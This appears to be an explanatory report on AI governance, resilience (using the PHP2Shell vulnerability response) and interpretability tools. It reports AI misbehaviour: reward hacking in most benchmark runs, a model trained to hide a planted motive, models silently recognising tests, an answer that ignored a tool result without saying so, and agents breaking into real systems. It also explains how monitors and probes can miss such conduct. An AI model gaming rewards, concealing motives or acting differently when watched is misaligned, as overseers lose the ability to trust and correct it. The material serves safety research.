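On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to impose a halt without waiting for Congress. Public Citizen and the Alliance had also signed the September letter, which described its demands as a minimum.

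The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs also say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the harm.

Opacity is central to the plaintiffs' case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) calls the companies' systems "black boxes" and argues that builders can't protect the public from systems they don't understand well enough. Amodei started from much the same premise in 2025 and concluded that companies should pay for more interpretability research. To justify a halt, the plaintiffs need to show that the danger is too great to accept while that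 research continues. They cite the year's incidents and statements by the companies' own leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

A halt to frontier AI development is a lot to ask of a state court. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had already found lawyers cautious about whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster. Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which amounts to compulsory inspection of one company. Eight other states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Nobody can yet prove that an opaque model is aligned, so this condition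 could also work as a halt.

### Liability, and what a company can't pay

Liability requires the least scientific understanding of the model, because a court can decide a claim for damages without an explanation of the model's activations. It has to establish what the company did, what harm followed and whether one caused the other, and it may also ask whether the company took reasonable care. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs, for example, accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT and introducing it carelessly. EPIC, a privacy organisation, notes that the state wants the court to find that the company breached its duty of care to consumers. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) lists seven new product liability actions against OpenAI in its review of a single month. Liability also leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, which usually knows more about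 them than a regulator does.

A company can't lose more than it owns. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost is $1 billion a year. A firm with $100 billion in assets has an expected loss of only $100 million a year, and the other $900 million falls on victims or taxpayers.

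Suppose a safeguard would cost the firm $300 million a year and halve the risk. Society would gain $500 million a year, but the firm would save only $50 million, so a firm that responds to liability alone would reject the safeguard. It also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller, because it would go bankrupt whether the harm was $1 trillion or $200 billion.

Compulsory insurance would fix part of this problem. If the firm had to insure the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year plus the insurer's costs, payable before anything went wrong. The firm would buy the safeguard because it would cut the premium by $500 million. Victims would also have an insurer to pay them.

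However, the insurer can offer that discount only if it can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.05% one. It has no record of past AI catastrophes, so it would need much the same access to the model as an inspector. The insurer would therefore have to understand the model, which liability alone did not require.

Insurers can run out of money too, and no payout can compensate people who have died. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's November filing for its planned share sale, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list remote risks in such filings to protect themselves from investors, so the warning is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But it does suggest that any compulsory cover would need a cap. With $200 billion of cover on top of its own $100 billion, the firm in the example would face $300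 million of the $1 billion expected cost. The safeguard would then save the firm $150 million, and the firm would still reject it.

Liability can also discourage a company from finding out how dangerous its product is. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning businesses that internal documents, such as an engineer's email about a design fault, may later help lose a case. The nonprofits' suit, which uses executives' public warnings against them, gives builders another reason to keep quiet. Casper and colleagues would make documentation compulsory and let courts compare a builder's records with those of its competitors, so a company could no longer protect itself by writing nothing down.

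### Three objections

Rules written too early may lock immature tests into law. Amodei's essay on policy mentions two versions of this worry. One, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. The other, the Collingridge dilemma, is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. The usual reply is to put the duty in the statute and let an agency revise the tests. Hashim criticises Anthropic's draft for failing to do this. The draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, and because it would override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could tighten the rules.

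An agency can replace an outdated test, but it can't guarantee that the new one will be reliable, because reliable tests are hard to design for models that can tell when they are being tested. A government licence based on an unreliable test could give the public more confidence than the evidence supports. Licensing before release therefore depends on research into tests that models can't recognise, and a funder who wants licensing has a reason to pay for some interpretability research as well.

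A second objection is that rules favour large firms. A $5 million audit would add 0.05% to the costs of a company that spends $10 billion, but 5% to those of a company that spends $100 million. Critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit itself, for supporting regulation at all. Legislators can exempt small developers by applying the rules only above a certain level of computing power or cost. Casper and colleagues accept that these are imperfect measures of danger, but think that for reporting rules the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. This seems right for registration but less convincing for licences, because a mistaken threshold could keep a harmless product off the market and the largest companies can send the most staff to the meetings that decide the test.

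The third objection is that strict rules push work abroad. The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale partly for fear of losing ground to China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that limits on American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the American models they distil (train their own models on) would be less capable and there would be less to steal. That holds only while Chinese developers depend on American work. For rules that require permission before release, a better reply is that they can apply to every model sold in the US, wherever it was trained. A company that moved abroad would still need approval to reach American customers, though the rules would not cover what it did with the model elsewhere.

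This objection applies more strongly to a halt than to the other demands. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and everyone would lose its benefits. The essay does support legal limits on speed, along with audits and evaluators placed inside companies. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that a country that stopped might have to start again from a worse position. Supporters of a halt can answer that a late start is better than a disaster, but to be persuasive they need evidence that the disaster is reasonably likely.

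### How much evidence should come first

Many people have wanted that evidence before governments act, and Casper and colleagues collect examples. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a safety bill in 2024 and called for rules based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing regulation until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of other computer systems. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody has the past data needed to calibrate an estimate of catastrophe. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. This is a sensible starting position, because a government that acted on every imagined disaster would ban a great deal of useful technology.

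Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. A poor understanding of the risks can justify delaying substantive rules, but it also justifies process rules, because they produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues propose 15 process rules, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they found that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. Several states have since passed disclosure laws.

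Proponents also argue that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to reveal and researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before it broke apart during its tenth.

Casper and colleagues' comparison with the tobacco industry, which called for more research to delay regulation, is weaker. It shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, not that Bommasani's group was doing so. Casper and colleagues do report that five of the group's 17 authors had industry ties that their article didn't disclose. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they don't refute its argument.

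The two sides disagree less about disclosure than they seem to. Bommasani's group reserved its high standard of evidence for highly committal policy and called for incident reporting. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules. The two sides still disagree about whether to require permission or a halt, but the evidence on permission has changed. Amodei wrote in mid-2026 that the risks were "clearly here", citing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, and in incidents that summer, agents broke into real systems. This evidence justifies binding rules on cyberattacks and loss of control, even by a fairly demanding standard. Such rules are harder to justify for biological weapons, because Amodei said only that those risks may soon follow.

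The case for a halt still rests mainly on forecasts. People recovered from the break-ins in the incidents, so critics can fairly say that these don't prove the permanent loss of control the nonprofits fear. But a rule that takes effect only after such a loss is proven can't prevent it, so the two sides have to argue about a halt using forecasts that neither side can verify.

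## The case for preparing society to withstand AI failures

The case for putting interpretability first and the case for a halt both depend on forecasts. People who put resilience first look for investments that reduce harm whichever forecast proves right and whichever model causes it. A hospital with working backups loses less when its computers are breached, whether the intruder is a criminal, a criminal using AI, or an AI agent that has strayed from its task. Specialists in deep uncertainty, where informed people can't agree on the probabilities, call such investments robust.

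### Narayanan and Kapoor's position

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk, and they doubt that anyone can give a calibrated estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but only as fast as people and organisations learned to use them. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades", which would leave time to notice harms and respond. The two present this as their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it.

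Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model's builder can't reliably block fraudulent emails without also blocking marketing, because the model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. They would put more of the defence where the email arrives, in spam filters and browser warnings. These work whichever model the fraudster uses, even if its builder took no precautions.

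They also think the alternatives could backfire. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might make sense if superintelligence were near and hard to control. But if AI turns out to be a normal technology, this policy would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few systems that could fail together. They therefore want governments to spend on reducing the uncertainty and to prefer measures that help in either case.

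In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee, in reply to readers who took "normal" to mean predictable or minor. They also recommend resilience against diffuse harms, which they concede they should have discussed more clearly.

In November 2026 they restated the position with Rishi Bommasani, whose group had asked for strong evidence before governments adopt drastic policy. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls AI transformative and expects its capabilities to keep improving quickly. It takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. The three researchers see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones,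 and still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence. This version of the argument can hold even if progress in the laboratory is very fast, provided that the effects outside it come more slowly.

### Where a society can stop a harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for this kind of preparation. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Controls on who may build or use a capability become less practical as more developers learn to build it, and they block good uses along with bad ones. Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation as a complement to these controls.

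Harmful use of an AI system can cause initial damage, which can then lead to wider consequences. A society can avoid the harmful use, defend against it so that it does no damage, or remedy the damage. Remedy includes both limiting the damage while it spreads and recovering afterwards.

| Step | Software | Disease | Essential services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid the harmful use | Check who gets the strongest hacking tools | Screen customers who order made-to-order DNA | Keep AI agents away from critical controls |
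| Defend against it | Find and patch flaws | Clean indoor air and stock masks | Have a person confirm dangerous commands |
| Limit the damage | Separate networks so that one break-in doesn't open them all | Test sewage to spot outbreaks early | Switch to manual operation |
| Recover | Restore systems from backups | Treat patients and vaccinate | Reopen the most urgent services first |

Suppose that attackers using AI plan 100 break-ins a year, each of which would cost $10 million, for a total of $1 billion. Identity checks and the threat of prosecution stop 30 of them. Patched software blocks 80% of the other 70, so 14 succeed. Separated networks halve the damage from each one, and backups halve it again, to $2.5 million. The yearly loss is then $35 million, even though every measure is imperfect. If a better model later helps attackers so that patching blocks only 40%, 42 break-ins succeed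 and the loss triples to $105 million. Without the separated networks and backups, that loss would be $420 million.

Early action matters more against disease because infections multiply. If cases double every four days, sewage tests that reveal an outbreak 12 days sooner let the response begin with an eighth as many cases. Air cleaning and masks slow most airborne germs, so health authorities can prepare them without knowing which germ will come, whereas a vaccine usually can't be finished in advance because it has to match its germ. All of these measures also help against natural epidemics, so they are worth buying even for someone who doubts that AI will help anyone make a biological weapon.

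Fallback procedures keep patient care, payments or water supply going while the computers are down. A hospital ward can go back to paper charts, but only if someone has printed the forms and the staff have practised with them. This preparation takes staff time every year and has no visible benefit until something fails, so it is easy to cut.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which a society assesses a risk, works out a response and puts it in place. How quickly people can complete that cycle became a practical question in October 2026.

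### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in.

People had known about one of the flaws for two years. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, an outside audit found it in 2024, when nobody knew how to use it to break into a system and the possible fixes risked breaking other software. The small security team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

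AI tools ended the delay. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, got PHP into OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and the security firm Calif began an audit under it. Calif reported the flaws on 11 August and demonstrated a working attack, though it credits another researcher with the original discovery. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits.

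The public fix came 71 days after Calif's report. Volker Dusch, a security engineer working with the foundation, explained part of the wait in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). The PHP project publishes source code, which other organisations package before it reaches most servers. The team gave these distributors the patch in advance and worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare, which could then protect sites that were slow to update.

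Secrecy held for most of that time. Then Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, rumours spread, and the foundation brought its announcement forward by a day. Chainguard, one of the distributors, released patched software more than six hours early, which gave attackers a chance to study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

Some attackers needed no such help, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the release. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggests that these attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said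 that none had worked yet. Website operators spent release day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

Many organisations took their websites offline in the meantime. The British government ordered dozens of official sites offline, and the BBC and local authorities also moved to protect their services (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). In France, the tax portal, the weather service and several ministries put up maintenance pages at the national cybersecurity agency's request, according to Yaktu's *Deux failles de PHP entraînent la mise hors ligne de nombreux sites* (2026). Japanese banks went offline too. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, warned of disruption during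 emergency maintenance and marked the work complete at 00:30 UTC on 22 October, EconoTimes reported in *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026).

Closing a site protects its data but denies people the service, so it works best where they have another way to get what they need. A taxpayer can usually wait a day, but someone who needs to make a payment may not be able to. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. The flaws turned out to be harder to exploit than Germany's cybersecurity agency had expected, but people deciding on 21 October whether to close a site could not count on that.

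### What damage followed

The confirmed damage was small compared with the alarm. On 26 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. A researcher at Perplexity recorded successful attacks on decoy servers, but *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) found no sign of the feared mass break-ins. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

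The most serious report, from the security company Dream, described a campaign by a suspected Chinese group that compromised 24 firewalls, two of which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Greig (2026) writes in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the intruders had taken passwords and private keys and probably still had access. Dream also found signs that they had used AI models. Another firm, GreyNoise, had counted at least six successful attacks by 29 October. These figures are minimums, since a careful intruder may go unnoticed for months.

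Most of the attacks in Dream's report took place on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the fix came out. CISA had given federal agencies until 29 October to install it. Smaller organisations often take longer because they have no security staff. Many systems will never get the fix. A scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, or about 15%, used versions the project no longer updates. The maintainers helped arrange fixes for some old versions, but Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might stay unpatched.

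Whittaker credits the mild outcome to coordinated disclosure and to luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. Nobody can say how much each contributed, but the case is good evidence for resilience against misuse. The patches and firewall rules were useful against any attacker, with or without AI, and people could write them without explaining a model's activations. They would also have been useful against an AI agent that attacked a PHP server by accident or against its builder's wishes.

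### Whether repair can keep pace

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It agrees with some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions, but for the opposite reason. The essay argues that because AI is abnormal, a country can't safely let its defences slow down while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

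The PHP case partly supports this criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt new technology slowly, but defence also depends on organisations. A small group can start using an AI hacking tool in an afternoon, but the defence is complete only when the owners of millions of servers have acted. The 2024 flaw went unfixed for two years because people couldn't agree on a remedy, and a better tool for finding flaws would not by itself have settled that disagreement.

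If owners install a fix at a rate that halves the number of exposed servers every ten days, attackers who need 30 days to turn the published fix into a working attack will find an eighth of the servers still exposed. Dusch says people can now develop such attacks much faster than before. If AI cuts the 30 days to three, about 81% of the servers will still be exposed, even though owners install the fix as quickly as before.

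Defenders can recover part of the loss by starting early. If large hosting companies with 60% of the servers install the fix before its release, the attackers in the example will find about 32% of all servers exposed after three days. The advance notice in the PHP case was meant to give defenders this head start. The benefit of starting early also supports Narayanan's advice to "improve resilience, promote diffusion", because a defender who has adopted capable AI can find and fix flaws sooner. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan can add that attackers face practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of exploiting PHP.

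But the head start depended on defenders having capable AI and finding the flaws before most attackers did. A builder can create that head start by giving defenders early access to a new model, and can undo it by releasing the model to everyone at the same time or letting someone steal it. Funders who favour resilience therefore have a reason to care about release rules and builders' security, even if they don't share the fears behind a halt.

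The case for resilience is weaker for irreversible harm, such as deaths in an epidemic before a vaccine is ready, than for losses like deleted files, which backups can restore. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their guide against "the false comfort of prediction" and against trying to prevent all harm. Their advice is sound for fraud or faulty software, where society can learn from early failures, but much less persuasive for a disaster that could happen only once.

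Recovery also depends on people still controlling the tools they need for it. Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples, and in such a case the useful measures come early in the chain, such as keeping AI out of critical controls or keeping enough trained staff to run a service without it. If a capable, misaligned system ran both the power grid and its backups, a plan to restore the grid from those backups would be of little use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan don't assume that AI will reach that level, so their disagreement with the critics does depend on a forecast, but only for the most extreme harms.

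## What interpretability tools have been shown to do

Backups are little use against a misaligned system that controls them, so protection from the most extreme harms depends on detecting such a system before its builder releases it. Behavioural tests may miss it if it can recognise a test. Researchers can instead look inside the system with four main kinds of white-box tool: sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing, activation probes and natural language autoencoders. All four have produced findings about large models, and builders now use some of them in daily monitoring. But researchers usually have nothing to check a given reading against, so it is much less clear how far to trust it.

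### Sorting activations into concepts

A large model computes lists of thousands of numbers for each word it handles. A sparse autoencoder rewrites one of these lists as a sum of a few fixed patterns of numbers from a dictionary it learned in training. For a model halfway through a poem, the sum might be 3 times the pattern for "rabbit" plus 1 times the pattern for "end of a line". The patterns come without labels, so a person or another model looks at the texts that trigger a pattern most strongly and guesses its meaning from what they have in common.

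The method suits exploration because researchers don't have to decide beforehand what they are looking for. But the dictionary may have no entry for a concept that was rare in the text used to build it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe these gaps as unpredictable, so a search for a hidden aim can miss it.

Google DeepMind found in 2025 that simple probes did better than autoencoders when researchers knew what they wanted to detect. This is probably because an autoencoder has to summarise everything in the activations with a limited dictionary, and loses whatever doesn't fit. A probe only has to detect one thing, and can use the full activations.

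### Tracing a single answer

Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the concepts behind a single answer. They start from the word the model produced and estimate how much the result would change if each autoencoder concept earlier in the computation were slightly stronger or weaker. They then draw the strongest links in a diagram called an attribution graph.

Anthropic used an interpretability tool during its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, after noticing that the model sometimes ignored the output of its own tools. In the test, a user asked the model to run code to solve a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately.

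The attribution graph suggested that the model had already computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this earlier result influenced the reply more than the tool's 92 did. Someone reading only the transcript might instead suspect a lie. Fraser-Taliente's team also translated the activations into text and found references to deception, but only at the point where the model wrote its answer. They concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone.

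Circuit tracing can help investigators, but each graph it produces explains only one answer to one prompt. Because researchers build the graph from autoencoder concepts, it also has the same gaps as the autoencoder's dictionary. The method is therefore better suited to explaining a known incident than to searching for unknown ones.

### A probe for cheating

An activation probe is a small formula that gives each activation a score. In the simplest version, researchers collect activations from examples of cheating and honest work, average each group, and subtract the honest average from the cheating average. Suppose each activation had only three numbers, and the averages were (2, 5, 1) for cheating and (2, 1, 1) for honest work. The difference is (0, 4, 0). To score a new activation, the probe multiplies it by this difference, number by number, and adds up the results. An activation of (3,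 4, 0) scores 16 and one of (3, 1, 2) scores 4, so a threshold of 10 would flag only the first.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing what the task's designer wanted. Goodfire tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Much of this was far milder than breaking into another company's computers, since the count includes behavior like copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem afresh.

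Goodfire found the internal signal by subtracting averages in this way, using simple made-up coding examples. To check what the signal represented, the researchers looked for the internet texts that produced it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on a speed test. Another described a program that cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image. Neither resembles the coding examples, which is good evidence that the signal tracks the general idea of gaming a measure. But both texts only describe cheating, so an agent honestly summarising a report on exam fraud might set off the probe too.

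The company reports that its probes catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss and that they generalize well beyond their training data. Because it sells interpretability software, an independent replication would be useful. Developers could use such a probe to pause a run in progress, or to find and fix tasks that reward cheating. Fixing the tasks also avoids training a model against its own monitor.

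Researchers can also change how a model behaves by adding a pattern of this kind to its activations, or subtracting it. Anthropic used this technique, called steering, to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Neel Nanda put that work first among the influential case studies in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk.

### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in ordinary words, so nobody has to label dictionary entries or interpret a diagram. Anthropic introduced the method, which uses three copies of the same model, in May 2026. Researchers leave the first copy unchanged and take activations from it. They train the second to describe an activation in text and the third to rebuild the activation from that text alone. A description scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

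The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error of the rebuilt activations to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If rebuilding from the text gives a squared error of 30 and guessing the average gives 100, the score is 0.7. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente's team taught the two copies to work with summaries of text, which raised their score to between 0.3 and 0.4. After the main training, they scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation was still missing from the descriptions.

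This score doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, and some early runs without the preparation on summaries produced increasingly garbled text while their scores rose. To check the finished versions for a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

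Another check was to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

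In a less obvious case, Opus 4.6's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, but a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no numbers for the model to copy, so the description had probably captured something that influenced its choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

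These descriptions take a lot of computation to generate. The tool writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Goodfire notes that Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. Describing 50 positions from each would take about 12 trillion tokens, whereas a probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the activation.

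Tools that need less computation may fill part of the gap. Anthropic's Jacobian lens lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, using a table of how small changes at that stage affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, makes a table for each group and discards most of the groups that give poor results. This version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original did, and it still needs only one simple calculation at each stage. They present the result as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

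### A model with a planted motive

The most demanding public test of these tools is an auditing game that Anthropic researchers devised in 2025. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on text that included documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Some were harmless, like putting chocolate in recipes, and others dangerous, like not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor wins by discovering the motive behind all these habits, which is to exploit known errors in the grading.

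Auditors won in the earlier rounds, but their success depended on access to the training data. An AI auditor could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the fake study. The autoencoder may have helped mainly by finding incriminating documents in the training data, and a real misaligned model might have no such documents to find.

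For the 2026 version, Fraser-Taliente's team trained both kinds of autoencoder on generic text and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the game, investigate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

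This is a real advance, and it is the best evidence so far that a white-box tool can find a motive that an auditor wasn't told to look for. Several details make it less impressive as a guide to auditing an unfamiliar model:

- The researchers read the activations at a point in the network where earlier work on the same model had already found the relevant concept. Tools trained on a later stage mentioned individual habits but missed the motive.
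- They extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules had undervalued it. They tuned the new rules against 22 reports graded by hand and then froze them.
- The tool helped auditors to explain the odd habits, but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.
- When auditors could search only the early training text, which contained the fake study, plain search worked well and the new tool added nothing.

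If ten audits were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one found the motive, but the builder would have ten reports, most of them wrong. The game has a grader who knows the answer and picks out the right report, whereas in a real audit someone would have to test each theory separately. The tool would therefore be useful mainly as a source of theories to test.

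### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an interpretability tool to investigate why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In five such transcripts, the tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity mentioned the eventual language long before the model wrote a word of it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed fixed on the idea that the user's native language was not English. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

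This case is more convincing than most because the evidence that confirmed the theory came from outside the model. Anyone with access to the training examples could read them and see the faults, whether or not they trusted the tool.

The audit's other main finding has no such confirmation. The researchers tried to estimate how often Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test without stating this in its output. They sampled 50 positions from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the description of any position referred to a test. More than 5% of responses met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model's written output never mentioned a test. The rate was 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. It was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

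The low figure for ordinary conversations is reassuring, since a tool that flagged everything as a test would have flagged those too. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic's internal coding work, the tool flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The discussion of testing had triggered it, just as a discussion of cheating might trigger Goodfire's probe. The tool can also underreport awareness of being tested that the model openly expresses. It did so on a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, apparently because 50 samples from a reply thousands of tokens long often missed the relevant passage.

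### The missing answer key

If a tool reports that a model was thinking about how to mislead its grader, no later event reveals whether it was. The maker of a pregnancy test, by contrast, can wait a few months and count how often the test was right. The rebuilding score doesn't help much, because it measures whether the description contains enough information to recover the activations. A description can score well and still include false statements.

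Researchers can easily check a description's claims about the text that the model was reading by looking at the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of these claims were false, and that this share stayed roughly flat as training went on. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description included a particular source that did not appear in the passage. Descriptions were right about general themes more often than about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers use these patterns to decide which claims to believe, but they derived them from claims about text, and nobody knows whether the patterns also hold for claims about a model's reasoning.

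When researchers have no known answer to check a reading against, they can change something that should move the reading in a known direction. To test readings of whether a model thinks it is being tested, they compared evaluations with real use, rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. The readings moved as expected each time, although some of the differences were within the noise. This shows that the readings respond to changes in test awareness, but not that they measure its absolute level. A reading of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested a fifth of the time, and Fraser-Taliente's team recommends using the figures only for comparisons.

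Planting a motive, as in the auditing game, gives researchers a known answer to check against, but a planted motive may be unusually easy to find. The fake Oxford study gave the model a name for what it was doing and 52 examples. A tendency that arises by accident from flawed rewards might not match any simple concept, and a model might be unable to put some of its internal information into words. For example, a model trained to misbehave when it meets a secret trigger may be unable to state the trigger, even though other white-box methods can detect it.

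Descriptions from natural language autoencoders mostly match what sparse autoencoders find in the same activations, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because neither tool's output can be checked against known correct answers. The copy of the model that translates activations into text is itself large and opaque, and it could add inferences that the activations don't contain. Probes and sparse autoencoders do much simpler arithmetic, so they are less likely to add information, though they may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

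The researchers also trained versions of the tool to answer questions about an activation. Rewording a question shifted the scores by as much as 10%. Direct questions also make fabricated answers harder to spot. If someone asks whether the model inferred that the user was Russian, a plausible guess looks the same as a true reading. The unprompted mentions of Russian in the language-switching case were stronger evidence because nobody had suggested the idea.

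### One bad transcript in ten thousand

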